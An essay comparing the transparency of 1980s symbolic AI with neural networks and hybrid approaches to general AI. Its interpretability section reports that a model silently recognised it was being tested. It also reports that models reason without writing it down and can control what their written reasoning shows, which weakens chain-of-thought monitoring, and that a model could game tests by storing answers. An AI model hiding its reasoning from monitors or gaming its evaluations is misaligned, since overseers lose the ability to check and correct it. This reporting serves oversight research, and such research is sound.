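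According to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. But Soloway and colleagues found that it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) says the most serious drawback of R1's approach is the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

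Rules are hard to maintain in large numbers because they affect one another. Take this simplified example of a program that fills computer cabinets.

- Rule A: if a disk drive has no place yet and cabinet 1 has room, put it in cabinet 1.
- Rule B, added later: if a disk drive has no place yet, cabinet 1 has room *and the order includes a tape drive*, put the disk drive in cabinet 2.

When both rules apply, R1's language selects the more specific one. Rule A therefore stops working for orders with a tape drive, and cabinet 2 may now be full when another rule is due to place a power supply there. Rule A's text has not changed, so an engineer who reads it will not see either effect.

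*A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* describes the same pattern in expert systems generally, where developers could add rules very easily but the new rules invariably affected the system's existing performance. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of rules. A system with 772 rules has about 300,000 pairs of rules, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. An engineer has to know which pairs interact, even though most never do.

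Yen, Juang and MacGregor argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that rules were also hard to understand and change because builders usually did not specify what each rule was meant to do. Clancey had found much the same with the tetracycline rule.

XCON's problems count against DARPA's hope in 1983 that someone could add a rule to a knowledge base without changing anything else. They do not show that rules are unusually opaque, because they are common in ordinary software too.

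### How names can mislead

Part of the apparent clarity of a symbolic program comes from the names its programmers choose. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built R1) criticised the habit of choosing suggestive names, which he called "wishful mnemonics" (Envisioning, *Wishful mnemonics*, 2026). If a programmer calls part of a program UNDERSTAND, readers may assume that it understands something before anyone has shown that it does. McDermott suggested using a label such as G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 performs some part of understanding.

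Here is a rule of the kind he had in mind, written in Prolog.

```
understands(P, S) :- hears(P, S), finds_meaning(S, M), believes(P, M).
```

It seems to define when a person P understands a sentence S with the meaning M. Here is the same rule with arbitrary labels.

```
g34(P, S) :- g11(P, S), g12(S, M), g13(P, M).
```

If the programmer also changes the names everywhere else, the computer draws the same inferences. But a reader of the second version has to find out what `g12` does. If it looks up S in a table of forty sentences, the program can "find the meaning" of only those forty. That was also true of the first version, but harder to notice.

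The rule about aunts loses its meaning in the same way. With arbitrary labels, it could equally be about towns, counties and countries: if Leeds is in Yorkshire and Yorkshire is in England, then Leeds is in England. However, anyone can check the aunt program against a real family, so its names are justified. McDermott's argument is a good reason to test what a named part does, but it doesn't show that readable names are useless. Without them, the engineers who maintained XCON would have found the work much harder.

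### Following Cyc's reasoning

Cyc was supposed to draw long chains of inferences from general knowledge, so tracing an answer mattered more than it did for MYCIN. But a complete trace can be too long to use. At a minute per step, checking a chain of 100 steps would take more than an hour and a half.

Checking the steps one at a time might not be enough either, because most of Cyc's assertions are only usually true. If each of 100 steps holds 99% of the time and the exceptions are independent, all 100 hold only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A careful reader could find every step reasonable and still accept a wrong conclusion. Cyc reduced this risk by looking for arguments against a conclusion, but it could find only those that its knowledge base supported.

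A trace of Cyc's mistake about the melted bronze statue can list the facts that Cyc used, but not the relevant fact that nobody had entered. Readers have to notice the missing fact from their own knowledge, which is easy when the subject is statues and much harder when it is unfamiliar.

Cycorp published little about how customers used Cyc's explanations, so it is unclear how well they could follow them. Checking whether Cyc had interpreted their request correctly was manageable for doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, since they knew what they had meant. If former employees are right that programmers often hand-coded answers, some traces would have been short and easy to read but misleading about how much Cyc could work out for itself.

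### What people can do with written rules

Written rules still have advantages over weights. An engineer at Digital could search XCON for every rule that mentioned a withdrawn disk drive and change those rules. If a family counts an uncle's wife as an aunt, someone can add that rule to the aunt program and see which line is new.

People can sometimes also prove that a symbolic system will never do a particular thing. Suppose the components in a cabinet must never draw more than 100 amps in total. The program starts with an empty cabinet, which draws nothing, and every rule that adds a component first checks that the new total will be no more than 100 amps. An engineer can therefore predict that the program will never break the limit, however many rules it applies and in whatever order, without tracing any of those orders.

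This is a much stronger guarantee than testing can provide, but the proof fails if someone has entered the wrong current for a component, and it covers only the property that the engineer stated. It is easy to write "never exceeds 100 amps" as a formula, but hard to write one for "gives good medical advice".

Nobody can yet edit a neural network as cleanly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons, the units of a network, to make a language model get one fact wrong. In *Part 2* (2026), they tested methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

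Deleting a line from a symbolic system does not always remove a fact either. If the aunt program also listed Jane as Tom's aunt and someone deleted that line, the program could still derive it from the other facts. But a single query would reveal this, whereas a fact that appears to have been removed from a language model can resurface under a different prompt.

### Reading neurons in 2026

The comparison has changed since the 1980s because researchers can now read much more of a neural network. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported far better results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits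 of one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90% figure, because it depends on how much weak activity researchers count and on what they consider one job. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which could be called one job or several.

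Shone and Dunlap found similar patterns with a different method, which looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when that neuron was active did not mention "John", so a neuron's label can depend heavily on how researchers study it.

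*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether descriptions of neurons were useful for prediction. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the kind of test McDermott wanted, although random text is a fairly easy comparison. A description such as "Colorado" might do much worse if the other passages were about Utah.

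Sceptics doubt that being able to read a model's neurons amounts to understanding the model. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton and Cammarata can both be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together, just as someone could read XCON's rules without knowing how they interacted.

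A language model's computation also has far more parts than R1's. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At the largest model's rate, a 500-token answer involves about 143 million neuron activations, compared with about a thousand rule applications for one of R1's orders. Researchers can group many of these activations together, but they can't trace them all by hand.

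Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, because a complete explanation has proved difficult and safety work already needs better tools. A team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

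One of the more promising partial tools turns a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description probably contains. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped find cases where the model had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind support monitors that Anthropic already runs, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

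The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so researchers need other ways to check them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Testing a method on a random network, like replacing UNDERSTAND with G0034, shows how much of the explanation came from the people looking for one.

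### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is much easier to read than neurons, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this monitoring as promising but fragile. A chain of thought resembles MYCIN's list of rules, but MYCIN could list only rules it had used, whereas a language model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

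Unwritten reasoning is becoming a bigger problem for people who monitor models by reading what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and later training could make models better at controlling what they wrote. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but Wang and colleagues expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

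Individual neurons in neural networks are more readable than most researchers thought in 2023, but models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. That decline strengthens the case for systems whose traces record the steps they actually took, provided that people can follow those traces.

### What a claim of transparency has to specify

Anyone who promises a more transparent route to general AI should first specify whether people will be able to read the system's parts, trace its answers or predict its behaviour. XCON's engineers learned that evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Anyone making the promise also has to specify who these people are and how much time they will have, because an explanation that satisfies a specialist with a week to study it may be useless to a doctor with five minutes.

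Prediction is the easiest of these to test. If a company claims that inspectors can understand its loan-decision system, it could give them a week to study the system, then ask them to predict its decisions on 200 new applications. If the system refuses 85% of applications, an inspector who always guesses "refuse" will score about 85%, so a score of 90% would be less impressive than it sounds. The test should include unusual cases, where common sense is a poor guide to the system's decisions. A second group of inspectors should use the best interpretability tools available to try to predict the decisions of a neural network that does the same job.

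For a hybrid system, the claim must also cover the neural parts. If a network labels a rock as a shadow, a vehicle can follow sound rules and still drive into the rock. A proof about the rules would be correct, but no one could have predicted the crash from it.

The two systems in such a test also need to be about equally capable. XCON configured computers, while a leading language model can write software, discuss medicine and translate. XCON was clear partly because it did less. A rule-based system that could do most of the intellectual work people do might need millions of rules, and nobody has shown that people could predict the behaviour of a system that large. Developers who expect their method to stay transparent could repeat the prediction test each time the system becomes more capable and publish the scores.

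## Present claims of a more transparent route to general AI, 2018 to 2026

People who promise a more transparent route to general AI than deep learning make claims of very different strength. The strongest is that general AI is near and will be built on something other than deep learning. A more common claim is that hybrid systems will produce it soon. The most modest is that symbolic parts will make deep learning safer or more reliable, whenever general AI arrives.

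Evidence for the modest claim gives little support to the bolder ones. For example, a proof checker's success at catching a language model's mistakes is a good reason to use proof checkers, but not to expect general AI by 2028.

### VERSES and active inference

The clearest example of the boldest claim came from VERSES, a small Vancouver company that announced a "New Path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) on 19 December 2023 (VERSES 2023). Its chief executive, Gabriel René, made the case in *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, writing, "Deep learning is not enough."

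OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first, and to help it instead. René believed that VERSES qualified. He gave no date, but the charter's example of when the promise would apply is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". On that reading, his claim implied a better-than-even chance of general AI by the end of 2025. He also said that the company's work was at an early stage and would complement language models, so even this claim allowed deep learning some role.

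VERSES used *active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who was the company's chief scientist. An active-inference program keeps a model of what might be causing its observations, with a probability for each possibility. It updates the probabilities with each new observation and chooses actions that the model predicts will bring about preferred outcomes or reduce uncertainty.

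Suppose such a program is playing a video game and considers a ball equally likely to be falling or bouncing. In the next frame the ball has moved up. If a bouncing ball does that 40% of the time and a falling ball 1% of the time, the program calculates:

P(bouncing | moved up) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98

An engineer who pauses the game can see that the program assigns 98% confidence to the claim that the ball is bouncing. This is an example of what René meant by "a transparent and human-interpretable decision-making process".

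VERSES researchers described a program of this type in *AXIOM* (2025). They built in a few assumptions, mainly that a picture consists of objects that move and interact in a limited number of ways. AXIOM learned from the screen which objects a game contained, how they moved and which interactions earned rewards. The researchers tested how well it played after 10,000 moves in a game, which is less than 17 minutes of play at ten moves a second.

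Built-in assumptions reduce the amount of data a program needs when they fit the task. AXIOM's assumptions fit simple video games well, and the researchers designed the test games themselves. It is much less clear what would count as objects and motions in a contract or a medical history. AXIOM's transparency also depends partly on people, because someone has to look at motion type 7 and name it "bouncing". That is easy for a ball, but it might not be for ten thousand types of event in an office.

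In June 2026 VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all its AI research and development. The board cited a lack of capital, the state of the product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Friston resigned. The interim chief executive, David Scott, said that four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed.

A company can run out of money even if its method is sound, so this is fairly weak evidence against active inference. It is stronger evidence against the claim in René's 2023 letter that the company's agents were already "matching and often surpassing" the best deep learning with far less data. A company that could show customers such a result would probably have found a buyer, especially when investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

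### Goertzel's Hyperon

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", expects it soon but does not want to abandon neural networks. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he called a breakthrough to human-level AI in 2026 possible but not probable, and wrote, "My best guess places the breakthrough in 2027-28". In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he gave 2029 as his date.

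Goertzel doubts that larger language models will produce general AI. His project, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, in which a system varies its programs and keeps the ones that work best. But he named Hyperon as only one of several possible routes, along with the architecture that Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, was developing. His dates are therefore forecasts of general AI by any route. If somebody else's neural network produces it in 2028, Goertzel will have been right about the date, but that won't be evidence for his method.

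*OpenCog Hyperon* is the main description of the design. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), Goertzel and colleagues put all of the system's knowledge in one store, the Atomspace, and introduce a programming language for it, MeTTa. The question about Tom's aunt looks like this in MeTTa:

```
(has-parent Tom Ruth)
(has-sister Ruth Jane)
!(match &self (, (has-parent Tom $p) (has-sister $p $a)) $a)
```

The first two lines store the facts. The third is a query for every `$a` who is a sister of one of Tom's parents, `$p`, and the computer returns Jane.

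So far this is close to Prolog with a different syntax. The Atomspace adds links that can point to other links, so the system can store a fact about a fact, such as a confidence level for the claim that Ruth is Tom's parent. It also stores MeTTa programs in the same form as everything else, so one program can find, read and rewrite another.

This flexibility reduces transparency. Digital's engineers struggled to predict what XCON would do after they changed its rules by hand. If Hyperon rewrites its own rules, people may be able to read each new version but will have even less chance of predicting the next one.

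Hyperon is at least the third system that Goertzel and his collaborators have built around an Atomspace, after the Novamente Cognition Engine and an earlier version of OpenCog. None of them can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a leading language model. Goertzel and colleagues present Hyperon largely as better infrastructure, faster and easier to scale up than its predecessors. ICOT built its inference machines on similar reasoning, and the machines worked but did not produce the intelligence ICOT expected. The comparison is imperfect because Hyperon can also learn, but Goertzel still needs to show that the earlier versions were held back by slow or awkward infrastructure.

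### Program synthesis and a virtual child

François Chollet, who designed a set of visual reasoning puzzles called ARC, co-founded the company Ndea in January 2025. Ndea is pursuing general AI through *program synthesis*, the search for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs, and uses deep learning to guide that search.

The search needs guidance because there can be too many possible programs to test quickly. For example, a puzzle might show three pairs of coloured grids and require the solver to find the six steps that turn the first grid of each pair into the second. With 100 basic operations to choose from at each step, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need more than eleven days to try them all. If a neural network uses the grids to narrow each step to five likely operations, only 5⁶, or 15,625, programs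 remain, and the computer can test them in about a sixtieth of a second.

The network can also make the search fail by leaving out an operation the solution needs. If its five suggestions include the right operation 90% of the time at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, the search will have the right operation available at all six steps only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

A person can read the resulting program and try it on new grids, but the network that guided the search is as hard to read as other neural networks. JIPDEC had also wanted machines that write their own programs, but ICOT barely started work on them. Ndea's idea is more plausible now because neural networks can make good guesses about where to search. But language models have also learned to write programs, and software companies already use them on a very large scale, so Chollet's method has to outperform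 a strong competitor at writing programs.

Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he directs. He argues for "small data, big task", by which he means that a system should learn from few examples while pursuing many goals of its own, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of text. In January 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a virtual child in a simulated home, and compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. The engineers give Tong Tong values, such as a liking for tidiness, and it learns to act on them. If it finds spilled milk, it may fetch a cloth without being told to.

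This design is transparent in a way that language models are not, because a person can look up which value led to an action. That is useful only if the values determine what the system does in new situations. The comparison with a child's age is also hard to check, because a real three-year-old can cope with a stranger's kitchen, while a simulated home contains only what the engineers put in it. The target "like a three-year-old" is more definite than JIPDEC's "approach that of a human being", but it leaves nearly as much room for argument about whether anyone has met it.

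### Marcus's case for hybrids

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote Lenat's last paper with him, makes a weaker and more defensible claim. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argued that AI needs the machinery of symbols, including structured sentences and a separate, updatable record for each person or object. Networks could in principle manipulate symbols or work alongside a program that does. Most researchers had instead built networks that avoid symbols altogether, which Marcus thought reflected the research community's habits rather than any logical necessity. He noted that in 2015 Hinton had compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once wrongly believed carried light.

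Six years later, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) called hybrid approaches "the most promising path" to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning. It stressed applications in which people need explanations and have to trust the result. It also called the field a "broad church", because researchers combine networks and symbols in many ways.

A broad definition of hybrid AI is sensible in research, but it makes claims about hybrids hard to refute. Nearly any useful system that contains both a neural network and a conventional program could count as a success for hybrids. Britain's definition of an "intelligent knowledge-based system" had the same weakness in the 1980s.

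### DARPA's third wave

DARPA returned to reasoning machines in 2018, when it announced a $2 billion campaign for a third wave of AI (DARPA 2018). It described hand-written rules as the first wave and statistical learning as the second. Third-wave systems would acquire new knowledge through "generative contextual and explanatory models" (DARPA, *AI Next Campaign*).

The headline figure overstates DARPA's investment in contextual reasoning. The agency's director, Steven Walker, said the money would cover all of DARPA's AI investments over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. Contextual reasoning was the main priority, but much of the total could go to ordinary machine learning.

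A later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), is a better guide to what DARPA would pay for hybrids specifically. When it launched the programme, DARPA (2022) said that learning from data lacked transparency and robustness and used unsustainable amounts of computing, while symbolic systems could come with assurances but broke down in the uncertainty of the real world. ANSR's researchers were to combine the two so that each made up for the other's weaknesses.

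In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, informally described trust as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task". Military work does involve such tasks. A commander who sends a drone to look for survivors does not list every valley, obstacle and kind of weather. But a proof covers only what engineers have stated exactly, and nobody can write a formula that defines a good search.

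Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) puts ANSR's budget at $9.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. It attributes the final drop partly to the programme probably nearing completion. The total is about $47 million, roughly a ninth of what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project, even before adjusting for inflation. So DARPA is exploring hybrids, but it is not staking its reputation on them as it did on machine intelligence in 1983.

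The evidence so far is thin. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, which describes a related project, says hybrids should be safer and take less engineering effort, but acknowledges that nobody has substantiated these claims in "convincing, scaled examples".

### Britain's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds high-risk research, had a more ambitious plan in early 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme aimed to put powerful AI behind a mathematical "gatekeeper". People would work with AI to write a model of, say, a power grid, and an exact statement of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid and supply evidence that, according to the model, the proposal would keep the grid within those limits. Operators would use the proposal only if a trusted program had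 checked that evidence.

The system that runs the grid could be a neural network that nobody understands. To see why, suppose a network controls a pump that fills a tank, and the tank must never hold more than 90 litres. The pump adds at most 5 litres a minute, and the network decides once a minute whether to run it.

1. The tank starts with less than 90 litres.
2. At 85 litres or less, another minute of pumping cannot take the tank past 90, so it doesn't matter what the network decides.
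3. Above 85 litres, the checker has to establish that the network always turns the pump off.

If all of this holds, the tank will never pass 90 litres. The checker looks only one minute ahead and doesn't need to follow the network's reasoning. In more complicated systems, the hard part is finding a formula that marks out the safe states. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) describes *neural certificates*, in which a network learns such a formula and a small, trusted program checks it. Like the proof about the current in a computer cabinet, this guarantee fails if the model is wrong, for example if it omits a stuck valve that lets in water.

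In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning for this work. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the skills the programme needed would soon appear without special funding, and that he would probably have rejected every team that applied.

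ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, says the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme turned first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall whose software comes with a proof. Such a firewall could protect a water system even if no government agreed to restrict AI.

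Dalrymple also expected proofs to be useful for training AI, because they are harder to cheat than tests. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists. If the trainers test the program on three lists, the model could store the three answers in it. A proof must show that the output is in order for every possible list. But a program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, so the trainers also have to require that the output contains the same items as the input. Ammann argues that as AI produces more proofs, trust will come to depend on such requirements and assumptions, so people most need to understand and audit these.

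The approaches divide the work between people and learning at different points.

| Approach | What people write | What the system learns | What stays hard to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | Assumptions about objects and motion | The objects, motions and rewards in a game | Large numbers of motion types without names |
| Hyperon | The store, the language and methods of inference | Weights, facts and new programs | The networks, and programs that the system has rewritten many times |
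| Ndea | Basic operations and a way to search | Which operations look promising | The network that guides the search |
| Tong Tong | Values and a simulated home | How to act on the values | Learned perception and skills |
| ANSR | Knowledge and safety requirements | Patterns in data | The learned components |
| Safeguarded AI | Models, requirements and a checker, increasingly with AI's help | A controller, and sometimes a certificate | The controller |

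Each of the hybrids keeps a learned part that people cannot easily read, so their supporters could more easily defend a promise of transparency for particular parts of a system than for the whole.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Supporters of other paradigms often hold the majority view among their colleagues about the limits of scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought general AI unlikely to come from "scaling up current approaches" (Fortune, 2025). The question covered current AI approaches in general, not only language models.

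Survey respondents also estimated the minimum share of techniques that would have to be symbolic for AI to reach human-level reasoning. The estimate was 50% or more for 61.8% of them and 25% or less for the rest (AAAI, 2025).

These results are weaker evidence of support for hybrids than they seem. Only a little over 55% of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% represents at most about 160 people, a third of the sample. It is also unclear what "50% symbolic" would mean. If a huge network finds proofs and a small program checks them, the symbolic part might do almost none of the computing but provide half of the system's reliability. Only 23.7% of those who answered thought that reasoning had to involve a formal system and a solver, so many respondents may have had something looser in mind than Prolog or Lean.

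Doubts about scaling don't imply that symbolic AI will succeed, either. LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", but the alternative he was building also relies on neural networks. A researcher could agree with the AAAI majority and still expect the missing idea to be a better way to train neural networks.

### A new paradigm that people cannot read

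Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disagrees even more sharply with people who expect language models to lead to superintelligence. He thinks a different and fairly simple method, more like the way the brain learns, will lead there instead. He guesses that once such a method does something impressive that language models cannot, it will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to build AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

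Byrnes does not expect this method to be transparent. A brain-like system would learn most of what it knows from experience, so its knowledge would be unlabelled. It could even be less transparent than language models at first, because researchers have spent years developing tools to study language models and would have had little time to study the new system.

Critics expect weaker versions of any new method to appear first. Companies could combine these with language models, and improvements would come over years rather than all at once. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in potentially lucrative technologies, but points out that a few simple inventions, such as wheeled suitcases, came long after they were possible. His guess of 0 to 30 person-years is hard to test in advance. Still, his argument shows that a forecast of a new paradigm needs separate evidence that people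 will be able to understand it.

### Deep learning in late 2026

Deep learning has advanced a great deal since the AAAI published its survey more than a year and a half ago. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that, without help, the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

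General AI had not clearly arrived, however. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). The models often stopped after their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. Deep learning's supporters are also accountable for their forecasts. Fortune quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026".

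These results do not quite refute the AAAI majority. Developers have made models larger, but they have also changed how they train them and added tools such as web search and the ability to run programs. A respondent could fairly say that this is more than scaling up the approaches of early 2025. But every model in these comparisons has a large neural network at its core, and none of AXIOM, Hyperon and Tong Tong has shown anything like the same range. Anyone who forecasts general AI without deep learning has to explain why a method so far behind would overtake one that is still improving quickly.

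### Proofs that Lean can check

Hybrids have had their most impressive success in mathematics. A neural model finds a proof, and a symbolic program called Lean checks it. People wrote the rules of logic in Lean by hand, and Lean applies them in the same way every time. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, and h is a proof that both are true. The theorem is that q and p are then both true. The proof, after `:=`, takes the right half of h, which proves q, and puts it before the left half, which proves p. Lean would reject the proof if the halves stayed in their original order, because the first half has to prove q.

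A research proof may need a vast number of such steps, but each one is still simple to check. A language model can use Lean to check them.

1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean's language.
2. The model writes a proof, often by translating an argument it has already found in ordinary mathematical prose.
3. Lean goes through the proof and reports any step that does not follow.
4. The model repairs the faulty step or tries another argument, until Lean accepts the whole proof.

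However unreliable the model is at step 2, Lean will reject a wrong proof. The main risk is at step 1, where someone may write a theorem that differs slightly from the one mathematicians care about. Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

In early November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof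 had been certified in Lean and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, October 2026). Lean is very good at catching sign errors in a proof, provided that the theorem is stated with the right sign.

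A checked proof lets people verify the answer, but the model that found it remains opaque. Anyone can run Lean on the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and confirm that each step follows. They cannot learn from it why the model tried that approach, or how the model would behave if asked to manage a company's accounts. Even the proof can be hard to understand after Lean has accepted it, so it mattered that experts had also read it.

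### Who deserves the credit

Supporters of hybrids have a good case that these proofs vindicate them. For years Marcus argued that neural networks would need symbolic machinery to reason reliably, and some of the most trustworthy results in AI now come from a network that works with a symbolic checker. The AAAI's panel had also expected breakthroughs from combining machine learning with formal reasoning. If developers also use the checker in training, rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, some of the model's skill comes from a program that people wrote by hand.

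Supporters of deep learning can reply that the network did the difficult part. Lean has existed since 2013, and other proof checkers are decades older, but none found proofs like these without a powerful neural model. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came without checkable code. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On this view, Lean is a tool, like a calculator, and using it does not turn a language model into the kind of system Marcus had in mind.

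Deep learning deserves most of the credit for discovering the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, while Lean deserves much of the credit for making the result trustworthy. There would have been no proof to check if the neural model hadn't produced one. Without Lean, mathematicians would have had to rely on experts to check the proof, with more risk of a missed error.

ARIA divided its funding in a similar way. It stopped funding specialised machine learning because it expected general-purpose models to acquire the skills anyway, and it spent more on tools that check the models' output. The modest claim about symbolic AI has done well here, at least in fields where people can state exactly what they want. These successes give much less support to Goertzel's and VERSES's forecasts, because the improvement behind them came mainly from larger and better-trained neural networks.

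## Turning the historical record into a probability

None of the large symbolic programmes of the 1980s produced general AI. How much that should lower the odds for someone who now promises general AI by a similar route depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the new one. The obvious cases to include are Japan's Fifth Generation project, DARPA's Strategic Computing, Britain's Alvey Programme, the European Community's ESPRIT and Lenat's Cyc.

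### Did the programmes forecast general AI?

Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project to learn whether earlier hype was a reason to discount current predictions. He concluded that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow expert systems that companies could sell. The collection of forecasts he used contained only three predictions of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were estimates of when computers would match the brain's computing power, so they had little to do with rules or logic.

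Many researchers were wary at the time. In 1984 Drew McDermott chaired a panel at which senior scientists warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI Winter".

The official plans were more ambitious than Muehlhauser's count suggests. His three forecasts came from individuals, but a JIPDEC committee also hoped that machine intelligence would approach a human being's. A standard textbook he quotes calls the Fifth Generation project "a 10-year plan to build intelligent computers". However, JIPDEC gave no date for its final aim, DARPA set targets for particular military jobs, and the Alvey Programme set no level of performance for its knowledge-based systems.

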